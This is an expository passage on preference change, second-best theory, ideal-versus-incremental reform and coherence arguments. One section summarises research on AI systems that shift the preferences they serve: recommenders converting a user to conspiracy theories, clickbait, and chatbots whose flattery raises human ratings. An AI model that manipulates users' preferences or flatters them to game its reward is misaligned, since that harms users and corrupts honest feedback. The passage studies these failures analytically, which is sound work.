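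The condition that long-run purchases do not depend on initial tastes may fail, as von Weizsäcker accepts. At least with two goods, V can still exist without it, but a person may then settle at a basket that V ranks below another one with the same price. No small change that she can afford looks like an improvement to her, and to reach the better basket she may first have to buy ones that cost more than she has. He suspects that whole countries are in this position, which is a risk for any programme of piecemeal reform. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for health care. He conjectures that V ranks the three systems differently, so that two of the countries could do better, but he doesn't expect any of them to switch.

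If the outcome depends on where tastes start, somebody else can also profit from changing them. Von Weizsäcker therefore suggests that an advertisement may be illegitimate if it keeps people at the worse resting point when they would otherwise have settled at the better one. He thinks cigarette advertising is probably an example. He is much less worried about entrepreneurs such as Steve Jobs, who launch products that most people would have rejected in advance but come to want once they have them.

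### AI systems that influence the preferences they serve

An AI system that learns from people's reactions can change their tastes without anyone planning it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what such a system should optimise. They start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

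Their *dynamic-reward* version adds the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can score well under one θ and badly under another. The system's actions affect both the world and the person's next θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

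In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob wants never to see them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If the system shows him some, he becomes one and wants always to see them, even if he were to stop believing in them. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state. Bob prefers whichever state he is in, like the person who always prefers wherever she is.

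A recommender system that maximises total clicks roughly maximises the sum of Bob's rewards, with each step judged by his preferences at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because natural Bob hates it, but each later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, the sum is highest if the system converts Bob and keeps him converted. Adding the rewards this way assumes that a point from the later Bob is worth the same as a point from the earlier one, which is the same unsupported assumption as in adding the rows for groups 1 and 3.

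Von Weizsäcker's definition would not count the conversion as an improvement, since natural Bob rejects the first step and nothing that happens later can make up for that. But it would not protect Bob from a system that converted him more gradually. If a hundred videos had the same result, each only slightly odder than the last, and Bob welcomed each one when it came, they would form an improvement sequence.

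Adding up real-time rewards is one of eight candidate objectives for the system that Carroll and colleagues compare. Most of them differ in which of Bob's past, present or possible future selves the system relies on to evaluate outcomes.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it is unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of each step's reward, by the person's preferences at that step | It can pay to make her easier to satisfy |
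| Final reward | The reward of all steps, by her preferences at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulating Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The reward of all steps, by her preferences at the start | It can lock her into those preferences, or make her miserable for their sake |
| Natural shifts reward | The reward of each step, by the preferences she would have had then without the system | The system cannot help her preferences improve any faster, and may still influence them |
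| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the course of her preferences unchanged | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The reward of the next step alone | Some harmful influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The reward of all steps, by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it may still lead her away from it |
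| ParetoUD | No single sum: the system looks for a Pareto optimal policy among those at least as good as inaction by all her possible preferences | Often only inaction qualifies |

Judging a system by a person's initial preferences gives it no reason to change those preferences, but it can still lead the system to push the person into a life they would hate. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it, so in either state he prefers the other. By his initial preferences, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then score every further step at −10. The natural shifts objective gives the same result, because without the assistant Derek would never have tried poetry and would have kept his ambition.

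Shortening the system's horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Some kinds of influence take many steps, and a system that looks only a few steps ahead will not find them or will not think them worth the initial cost. Carroll and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple case with two possible reward functions and no way back from the second to the first. If the person's average reward in the long run is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change whenever its horizon is long enough. But clickbait works in a single step. It raises a user's reward now and makes her distrust the recommendations later, which is a cost that only a system with a longer horizon would take into account. (People who discount the future at different rates could disagree about such a trade even if their tastes never changed.)

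ParetoUD is the proposal that Carroll and colleagues add to avoid having to decide which influence is legitimate. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. If EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π by the reward function for θ, then π is unambiguously desirable when

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ that the person could reach.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto optimal one. It treats the person's possible selves like the members of a society, and any of them can block a change. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, so the system leaves him alone. That seems right for Bob, but a therapist or teacher would seldom make much progress if every step had to satisfy both the current patient or pupil and everyone he might become.

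"Inaction" can also be hard to define. A video site has to show its videos in some order, and any order that might count as neutral will favour some tastes over others. Carroll and colleagues admit that the idea is difficult to apply in practice but think it is useful for theoretical analysis.

Their toy examples assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how the system's actions change them. These examples are enough to show that an objective isn't safe in general, since that takes only one bad case, but they don't show how often deployed systems go wrong this way. Their links to real training methods are looser. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to final reward, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them, so flattery or false authority may raise the score. Flattering chatbots and clickbait are both well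 documented and fit the model, but they could also have other explanations.

The same mathematics can describe cases that people judge differently, which is perhaps the most awkward point for anyone hoping to find the right formula. If Bob's story involved not conspiracy theories but classical music lessons, which he expects to hate but would come to love, every number could stay the same, yet many people would now want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure sometimes isn't enough to determine the right objective, so somebody has to judge which changes of mind are legitimate. They are cautiously optimistic that designers can find acceptable compromises, because people manage without a theory when they help friends whose preferences are changing. When only inaction passes their test, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

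## Must one know the best state in order to improve?

In von Weizsäcker's theory, a consumer can settle at the worse of two resting points because no small change she can afford looks like an improvement. A society can get stuck in a similar way even if nobody's tastes change. Political philosophers disagree about whether reformers need a picture of the best possible society to avoid this. John Rawls thought of a perfectly just society as a long-term goal that real societies should work towards, usually in gradual steps. His critics think reformers can look for the next improvement without knowing where the steps will end.

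### Comparing two mountains and finding the highest

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen challenged Rawls's view in 2006 and again in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). As Wiens (2017) explains in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, Sen compares a society's justice to a mountain's height and a perfectly just society to the highest mountain. A surveyor can tell that Mont Blanc is higher than Ben Nevis without knowing about Everest. Similarly, people can judge that one society is more just than another without knowing what perfect justice would be.

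Sen adds that knowing the ideal state would not be enough to compare the others. A society can fall short in liberty, equality, welfare and security at once, and a description of the ideal does not determine how to weigh one shortfall against another. Someone who knows only that E is group 1's favourite state for the school needs the rest of the group's row to tell whether it prefers P or W.

John Simmons replied in 2010 that reformers should aim for the highest ground, not just higher ground. A climber who takes every upward step may end up on a foothill and have to descend before she can climb any higher. To avoid this, she has to know where the highest peak is and which routes lead there.

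These arguments are compatible, because Sen asks whether a given change is an improvement and Simmons asks which improvements to choose, given what they make possible later. Simmons also assumes that the summit is worth a detour. Someone who thinks politics is mainly about escaping famine and persecution may not care much about the summit. If the landscape slopes up to a single peak from every side, like Mount Fuji, Sen's climber will reach the top anyway.

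### Why a step towards the ideal can make things worse

Economists have a precise version of Simmons's worry. In the standard theory, an economy reaches an optimum only if it meets a list of conditions, such as that every price equals the full cost of producing one more unit. *The General Theory of Second Best*, published by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in 1956, showed that if one condition cannot be met, the best remaining option is generally to depart from the others too, rather than to meet as many of them as possible. James Meade had already studied several particular cases.

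Suppose that one factory makes all of a town's paint. Each litre costs £2 to make and does £4 of damage to the river. If q thousand litres are on sale, they all sell at a price of 12 − q pounds. The town's net gain, in thousands of pounds, is what buyers would have been willing to pay, minus the production costs and the damage:

W = (12q − q²/2) − 2q − 4q = 6q − q²/2.

The ideal town would have two things that the real town lacks: competition, which pushes the price down to the producers' costs, and a pollution tax of £4 a litre, which makes producers pay for the damage.

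| | Price | Litres sold | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax (present) | £7 | 5,000 | £17,500 |
| Competition, no tax | £2 | 10,000 | £10,000 |
| Monopoly, with tax | £9 | 3,000 | £13,500 |
| Competition, with tax (ideal) | £6 | 6,000 | £18,000 |

A monopolist sells less than it should, and a producer who ignores the river sells more than it should. At present the two faults nearly cancel out. If the town corrects only one of them, it becomes more like the ideal town and also worse off. If the tax is politically impossible, the best price is £6, which is £4 above what the paint costs to make, so the town should not want full competition either. (Here the markup does all the work of the tax, and the town loses nothing by going without it. With several goods, it usually would lose something.)

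The table also shows a landscape with two peaks. A reformer who makes one change at a time, and only if it helps, will keep the monopoly. Keeping it costs the town just £500, so getting stuck on a lower peak is not always a disaster.

*Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (2023), a post on the Blog of the APA, applies the idea to university admissions. If racial injustice has already affected applicants' schooling, a university that ignores race may end up with a less just result than one that considers it. This counts against the argument, made by some people, that universities should ignore race now because it would have no bearing on admissions in a perfectly just society. *The Epistemology of Second Best*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, extends the theory to knowledge, arguing that learning more does not necessarily lead to better decisions, even if the information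 is free.

The theorem of second best concerns the ratios between quantities that trade off against one another and whose values depend on each other, according to the blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. The post credits Wiens with showing that the best achievable state can still have something in common with the ideal, which the theorem does not rule out. In *Assessing ideal theories*, Wiens (2016) concludes that the theorem is not a compelling objection to aiming at ideals in general, though people who do so have to investigate causes and compare alternatives. In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, Wiens (2019) disputes the view, held by many philosophers, that the theorem matters only for choosing institutions and policies, and not for deciding which moral principles hold.

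Reformers who don't know how the parts of an economy interact still have to act. Ng has argued that when they can achieve neither the ideal nor the second best, meeting the ideal's conditions piecemeal is the best policy under quite general assumptions. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejects this and repeats that the effect of any one change depends on its context. The paint example shows how much a reformer could lose by following Ng's advice in the wrong town, but it doesn't refute Ng, since anyone who knew those figures could work out the second best.

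### Gaus's argument for a hard choice

The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that anyone who uses an ideal as a guide will constantly face such problems. He restated the argument in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, a reply to critics.

Gaus starts from the claim that a society is a combination of institutions, whose justice depends on how they work together. Describing the landscape of possible societies therefore takes two measures, one of how just each society is and one of how similar any two societies are in their institutions. Gaus borrows a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which an organism has N genes and the contribution of each to fitness depends on K others. If K is 0, each feature can be improved separately and there is one peak. If K is N − 1, changing a single feature can raise or lower the total by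 any amount, so a society could be almost identical to the ideal and still be terrible. In between, similar societies tend to have similar scores, but there are several peaks. Gaus argues that reformers need to know where the ideal is only in this middle case. With one peak, they can reach it by making one improvement after another, and in the most rugged landscape, a society's similarity to the ideal doesn't indicate how just it is.

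Gaus then argues that people know much more about societies similar to their own. They can predict the effects of a modest reform fairly well, but their models of how markets, bureaucracies and voters behave come from existing societies and may not apply to a very different one. He calls this the *Neighbourhood Constraint*.

Together these claims lead to what he calls *The Choice* between a fairly certain local gain and the pursuit of a much less certain ideal. In his example, a society can assign each of four tasks to a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 81 possible societies (ten tasks would give 59,049). A market socialist might score four of these societies as follows.

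| | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present society | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Vote on public goods | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Bureaucracy sets incomes | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Voting on public goods would make the society more like the ideal, but while incomes remain unequal the rich might control the vote, making the society less just. If a bureaucracy set incomes, the distribution would be fairer, but experts would gain power and the society would move away from self-government. The socialist must therefore choose between a society that scores 60 now and a route that starts at 40 and continues through societies she can't confidently score. She can't be confident that her ideal would score 100 either, and Gaus thinks she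 would almost certainly revise it if she got close to it.

The conflict depends on how she measures similarity. If she counted the tasks each society assigns differently from the ideal, the count would be three for both the present society and the one with bureaucratic incomes, so the local gain would not take her further from the ideal. Gaus accepts this and offers another ordering in which putting incomes under a bureaucracy is a step towards the ideal and the conflict disappears. He claims only that conflicts of this kind become practically certain as institutions multiply and interact more.

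Wiens reads Gaus's book as arguing that people who theorise about an ideal must always insist on pursuing it, because otherwise the theory would have no point. Wiens thinks this is hasty, because a picture of the ideal could help people see what they would be giving up, even if they then took the local gain. In his reply to critics, Gaus says only that people must often choose the ideal if it is to give them significant guidance. His example of a manufacturer also suggests a compromise. The firm puts most of its research teams on small improvements to its video recorder and lets a few try something radical, such as laser discs. This compromise is harder for a country, because a failed constitution is much harder to undo than a failed prototype.

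### Why diverse groups see more and agree less

Since the conflict depends partly on how people classify societies, someone who classifies them differently may see a way out. Gaus bases this on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which problem-solvers who represent a problem differently get stuck at different points and so can help one another. One of his illustrations comes from feminist criticism of Rawls, whose thought experiment has people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Neufeld and Watson, in *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, recall that Rawls originally described the choosers as heads of households and did not list their sex among the things they don't know. He changed both the description and the list after feminist philosophers objected.

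This worked because Rawls could recognise the changes as improvements by his own standards. But Gaus argues that the groups most likely to notice what a community has missed are also those whose standards differ most from that community's. He imagines a militant atheist and an evangelical Christian who each think the other is deranged and will never directly share an insight. Ideas might still pass between them if the evangelical talks to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist. But the diversity that helps people learn about justice also prevents them from converging on one ideal, so Gaus concludes that a free and diverse society will never collectively pursue a single ideal. He thinks people who care about finding out what justice requires should want to live in such a society anyway.

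Gaus calls this framework the *Open Society*. Its members have individual rights and markets, presume that whatever is not forbidden is allowed, and hold one another to some common rules. Gaus hopes that people with rival ideals could all accept it, which is closer to agreeing on a procedure than on an end state.

### Two objections to Gaus

Wiens objects that Gaus assumes every society comes with a justice score and says almost nothing about where the scores come from. People who disagree about what counts as improvement are disagreeing about those scores. Gaus replies that he left this out deliberately, because he wanted a model that would fit any theory of justice.

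Wiens also argues that the Open Society is itself an ideal. Gaus considers only societies with deep disagreement, ranks them by how well they accommodate diversity and sustain cooperation, and recommends the highest-ranked kind. Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick defended their ideals in much the same way. Gaus thinks this standard makes ideals too easy to find, since the best item on any list would count as one. Rawls wanted to know whether an achievable society would be truly just, and knowing that it ranked first among the options would not have reassured him.

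Gaus seems right that "best available" and "ideal" mean different things. But accommodating diversity is still a standard, and some people reject it. He admits that people who put the purity of their own code above living with others cannot accept the Open Society's rules. His framework may have more supporters than any one ideal of justice, but it still needs an evaluator.

Neufeld and Watson deny that followers of Rawls face The Choice. On their account, citizens begin with local injustices and propose reforms that others could reasonably accept, such as public funding of election campaigns, universal health care and limits on inheritance. They then check that these reforms fit together, which may gradually give them a picture of a fully just society. Each reform appears to be both an improvement now and a step towards what Rawls called a property-owning democracy, in which wealth is widely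 spread from the start. Neufeld and Watson also object that Gaus's historical examples of people sacrificing local gains for an ideal come mainly from communist movements.

Gaus answers that it isn't enough for reforms to be compatible, because compatible institutions can still interact badly. The paint town example supports him, since competition and the tax work well together but each does harm alone. But the example was made up to show that this can happen, so it isn't evidence that it does happen with campaign funding and health care. Neufeld and Watson concede that they could be wrong about particular reforms, but Gaus hasn't shown that they are.

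### A simulation of the two strategies

Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026), in *Pursuing social progress*, complain that both sides have been guessing how large these trade-offs are. In their computer model, each square of a 33 by 33 grid represents a possible society. Squares close together represent similar societies, and an agent can move only to one of the eight squares around it. The program gives every square a value, without sharp jumps between neighbours, and makes one square the ideal.

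Each *local climber* moves to the most valuable neighbouring square and stops when none is better than its own. An *ideal-seeker* knows where the ideal is but can judge the value only of nearby squares. It moves to the most valuable of the three neighbours closest to the ideal, even if that square is less valuable than its own. Hankins and colleagues generated 500 landscapes for each odd number of peaks from 1 to 19 and put 250 agents of each type into every landscape, for a total of 1.25 million runs per strategy.

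They then removed between 3% and 39% of the squares at random, to represent societies that cannot exist in practice. An ideal-seeker now gets stuck if all three squares it is considering are missing. This experiment had 16.25 million runs per strategy.

| | Ideal-seekers, no obstacles | Climbers, no obstacles | Ideal-seekers, with obstacles | Climbers, with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the ideal | 100% | 35% | 67% | 31% |
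| Average final value, all agents (ideal = 100%) | 100% | 73% | 79% | 70% |
| Average final value, agents that fell short | none fell short | about 58% | about 37% | about 56% |
| Steps that went downward | 17% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Share of path below starting value | 12% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Ended below starting value | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

By Hankins and colleagues' own definition, the 73% is an average over all climbers, including the 35% who reached the ideal and count as 100%. At one point, however, they describe it as the average value of the lesser peaks where climbers get stuck. If x is the average for the climbers who fell short, then 0.35 × 100 + 0.65x = 73, so x is about 58. They use the same method for the second experiment, where it gives 56% for the climbers who fell short.

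Gaus had suggested that climbers would do as well as ideal-seekers if there were a single peak. In these landscapes, when there was only one peak, just 54% of climbers reached it. The others stopped on flat ground, where no neighbouring square was better. Climbers overall averaged 59% of the ideal's value, and those who fell short averaged only about a tenth of it. Extra peaks made the ideal harder to reach but left climbers who missed it with a higher value. With nine or more peaks, just 29% reached the ideal, but those who fell short averaged about 69% of its value, which raised the overall average to 78%.

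The ideal-seekers' sacrifices could be serious if each step takes a generation. In the first experiment, about one generation in six would make things worse, and one in eight would live in a society worse than the original one. Hankins and colleagues counted the downward steps but didn't measure their size, so the sacrifices could be slight or terrible. The people making them would often die before anyone reached the ideal, so Little's complaint about improvements that never compensate the losers applies here too.

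Obstacles hurt the ideal-seekers much more than the climbers. With 6% of squares missing, 98% of ideal-seekers reached the ideal. With about a third missing, only 39% did, and 13% ended up below where they had started. The ideal-seekers still had the higher average over the whole experiment, but the climbers' failures were milder. The better strategy therefore depends partly on how much risk people are willing to take, which Hankins and colleagues say their model can't settle.

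### When people disagree about the heights

Hankins and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the value of every society, and that these values stay fixed while the agents move. They defend using a single measure partly because there might be no single ideal to pursue without one. They leave disagreement for future models.

The percentages therefore describe what one evaluator loses under each strategy. If three groups with different standards shared the grid, each would have its own landscape over the same squares. "All ideal-seekers reached the ideal" would then mean that everyone reached one group's ideal. The other groups might dislike the destination as well as the downward steps towards it. If the evaluators' standards also change along the way, because they learn or their preferences adapt to new circumstances, even the group that chose the destination may prefer somewhere else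 by the time it arrives.

Making local improvements requires less agreement than choosing an ideal, because people only have to compare the present state with similar alternatives. This is probably the best reason to follow Sen when ideals are contested. But Neufeld and Watson point out that utilitarians and followers of Rawls might support the same reforms for a while, until a reform that brings society closer to one ideal takes it further from the other. They think it helps to have at least a rough idea of both ideals before starting, even if small improvements by either standard would eventually lead to its ideal.

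In the school example, only group 2 prefers W to P, so W would lose a vote at P. Groups 1 and 2 both prefer E to P, so suppose they move the school there together. Group 1 has now reached its highest peak in a single upward step. But groups 2 and 3 both prefer W to E, so a majority now favours moving to W, which is group 1's worst state. To foresee this, group 1 needed to know how the other two groups ranked the states as well as its own ideal.

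## Does a coherent agent need a single objective?

Suppose the head teacher now has to please only herself. She cares about exam results, breadth and stability, and scores the three states by these values as groups 1, 2 and 3 did, so she is as divided as the school was. Many economists and AI researchers hold that if she is rational, she must trade her values off at consistent rates, so that she acts as though she were maximising one number. They combine a theorem about preferences that meet certain conditions with arguments that people whose preferences break those conditions will lose out by their own standards.

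### Four conditions on preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between lotteries, like the ones behind the scores in the school table. Its usual modern form has four conditions, or axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now have to hold for lotteries as well as states. The other two are:

- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble with X as the prize to the same gamble with Y as the prize, whatever she gets if she loses.
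- *Continuity*: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she would accept some small enough risk of Z to get X instead of Y. There is also some chance of X so small that she would rather have Y than take that chance and otherwise get Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that

X is at least as good as Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y),

where EU(X), the *expected utility* of X, is the sum of p × u(outcome) over X's possible outcomes, and p is each outcome's probability.

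The theorem allows for conflicting values. If the head teacher would always give up two points of stability for one point of exam results, she can care about both and still maximise one function. She doesn't have to calculate anything, because her preferences only have to match the function. But the theorem doesn't show that anything bad happens to someone who breaks an axiom.

### Paying to go round in a circle

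Two reasonable values can produce a cycle of preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines someone who likes sweet coffee but wants to eat less sugar. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in each pair she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one and three, so she prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

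To show why this might be irrational, Gustafsson tells a story set in 1955, in which a university offers someone a choice of contracts.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in prestige costs her only a little money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more, which is a lot of money to her. If she starts with A, the dean can pump her as the dealer pumped the stamp collector, charging her $20 a swap to move to C, then to B, then back to A.

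If she knew the dean's plan, she could avoid this by reasoning backwards. She would see that if she accepted the second offer, she would also pay for the last swap and end up back at A. She prefers C to A, so she would stop after the first swap.

Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean now lets her pay $20 to keep A for good. If she refuses, he will offer her B for free, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C for free. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing. She would take C at the last offer. Knowing this, she would take B at the second, because she prefers B to C. The first offer is then effectively a choice between paying $20 to keep A and getting B for free, and she prefers A to B by more than $20. So she pays for a contract she could have kept for free, even though she foresaw every step. In a longer version, she pays over $1,000,000.

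The argument assumes that at each stage she compares only the options still open to her, a principle Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*. Someone who resolved at the start to refuse everything, and stuck to it, would keep A without paying. Gustafsson rejects this solution, but the principle is much more controversial when applied to people who lack a preference.

### Two careers and an extra dollar

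In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers a person choosing between careers as an accountant and as a musician. Suppose neither career is better for her. If they were equally good, adding a dollar to the accountant's salary would make accounting better. But the extra dollar probably wouldn't make it better, so the careers are not equally good either, and her preferences are incomplete.

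Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. Joseph Raz used this kind of test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to identify options that reason does not rank. Ruth Chang agrees that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they may be related in a fourth way, which she calls being *on a par*. "Incomparable" here covers both views.

A sceptic might reply that one career is better but the person doesn't know which, and that an extra dollar wouldn't remove that doubt. This objection is serious because the argument relies on the premise that neither career is better, which is hard to be sure of in a particular case. But to defend completeness this way, the sceptic has to find a hidden ranking behind every such choice, including the one between the pyramids and the panda. The objection that a dollar is too small to notice is less convincing. She would certainly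 notice a $500 raise when comparing two accounting jobs, yet it might not settle her choice between accounting and music.

*Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) calls the completeness axiom "normatively dubious" and argues that dropping it allows for rational framing effects, in which how the options are described affects the choice.

### Several functions in place of one

Thornley scores the careers on love and money, and supposes that the person's exchange rate between the two is imprecise. Love can have any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and money gets the rest. Checking the two extreme weights is enough.

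| | Love | Money | Total with love at 0.4 | Total with love at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accountant) | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| A+ (accountant with a raise) | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B (musician) | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

She prefers one career to another if it scores at least as high in both of the last two columns and higher in at least one. She therefore prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and A or between B and A+. No single function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give B the same number as both A and A+, while giving A+ a higher number than A.

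Robert Aumann published the first well-known treatment of the problem in 1962, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. His approach keeps one function, which gives X a higher number than Y whenever the agent prefers X. The reverse need not hold, so the function also ranks pairs that she doesn't. In the table, the column with love at 0.4 is a function of this kind, and it ranks A above B although she has no preference between them. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of functions can represent the preferences exactly, gaps included, if they satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity. If U is the set, then

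X is at least as good as Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every function u in U.

Robert Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) extends the idea to agents whose beliefs are also imprecise. Nau drops completeness from a standard list of axioms for choice under uncertainty. The remaining axioms give a set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. Nau has to strengthen another axiom to get a set in which each member pairs one probability distribution with one utility function.

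A set of functions can rank two lotteries even when it can't rank their prizes. Suppose that a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains job offer A and which contains B, and that the left envelope also contains a bonus worth one point of money. The left envelope has the higher expected score under both functions, with 5.6 against 5.0 when love is at 0.4 and 5.4 against 5.0 when love is at 0.6. Yet if she could see what was in the envelopes, she would not prefer the left one's contents however the coin had landed, because she would be comparing an accounting job with a musical one.

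Francis and Gustafsson (2025) call such cases *Opaque Sweetening* in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They argue that she should prefer the left envelope because it offers better outcomes with the same probabilities, and they reject the principle that would permit her to take the right envelope. That seems correct, since she gets the bonus whichever job is in the left envelope.

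Inferring too many preferences from a gap can also lead to a cycle. Thornley points out that this happens if an agent prefers one lottery to another whenever the first sometimes turns out better and never turns out worse, counting incomparable results as "not worse". In the next table, a minus sign means one point less money and a plus sign means one point more.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
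| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B− | A+ |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A− | B+ |

Lottery 1 beats lottery 2 because B is better than B−, while B and A+ are incomparable. By the same reasoning, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. The set of functions avoids this cycle because each function gives a transitive ranking, and one option is preferred to another only if every function ranks it higher.

### Are there coherence theorems?

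AI safety researchers are interested in completeness because of an argument about what advanced AI systems will be like. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes the idea that, whatever an agent cares about, it does best by giving outcomes consistent values and maximising their expected total. If so, any pressure on AI systems to stop wasting resources would also push them towards having a single objective. Many writers have cited "coherence theorems" in support, meaning theorems which imply that an agent is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy if it can't be represented as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none.

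In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems cited for the claim that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and found that none of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies, and neither is Leonard Savage's, which derives the agent's probabilities from her preferences as well. The Dutch book arguments show that someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they place no constraint on preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does link expected utility to avoiding dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

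Some readers thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too strict. Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, later presented one for a world without chance, where the agent cares only about the final state. But Thornley's main point, which is about completeness, doesn't depend on how strictly one uses the word "theorem". The remaining support for completeness is the money-pump argument, whose conclusion depends on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

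Chang suggested the relevant money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. Suppose the person choosing a career has A+, the accounting job with the raise. A dealer offers to swap A+ for B, and then B for A. She has no preference against either swap, so she may accept both. She would then have A, the same job without the raise, and like the professor would have lost money for nothing.

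Unlike the professor's preferences, hers don't compel her to make the swaps. Thornley suggests she adopt a policy of never choosing an option if she has already turned down one she prefers. After giving up A+ for B, she will refuse A.

This policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that she knows which swaps are coming, can predict her own choices, and has transitive preferences. Suppose it made her keep B when she preferred A. Since she prefers A+ to A, she would also prefer A+ to B. Both possible results of the first swap would then be worse than A+, which she already had, and she would have foreseen this and refused the swap.

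The policy does break Decision-Tree Separability, which says that if someone who never had A+ may swap B for A, then so may she, because having had A+ makes no difference to what she can get now. Gaps in rational agents' preferences therefore expose them to losses if they must follow this principle, but need not if they may take account of options they have turned down. Thornley's position seems stronger for predictions about AI systems. Gustafsson aims to say what rationality requires, but those who predict that AI systems will have complete preferences need to explain why a capable system would not adopt an easy policy that protects it from these losses.

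### The agent as a committee

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, pictured an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee. Each member maximises a utility function, and the committee changes what it has only if no member objects. If one of two members wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, the committee will trade a pizza with either topping for one with both, but it will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. He also thought that a financial market behaves like such a committee, because what it "prefers" depends on how past trades have distributed wealth among the traders.

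This is close to the representation by a set of functions, but it adds a rule that the committee keeps what it has when its members disagree. The rule prevents the committee from losing the raise by trading A+ for B and then B for A. But if the committee starts with A and could swap it for B and then B for A+, it will refuse the first swap and miss the raise.

By 2023, Wentworth had changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that the members of such a committee would do better to sign a contract, and that the contract would give the committee a single objective. In their example, John and David share pizzas and score three toppings as follows.

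| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. John therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on 30% of evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, while on the other 70% they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni.

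| Plan | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto every swap | 30% | 70% | 0% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Allow every swap | 0% | 30% | 70% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Always allow mushroom to anchovy; allow anchovy to pepperoni 3 times in 7 | 0% | 70% | 30% | 2.7 | 1.6 |

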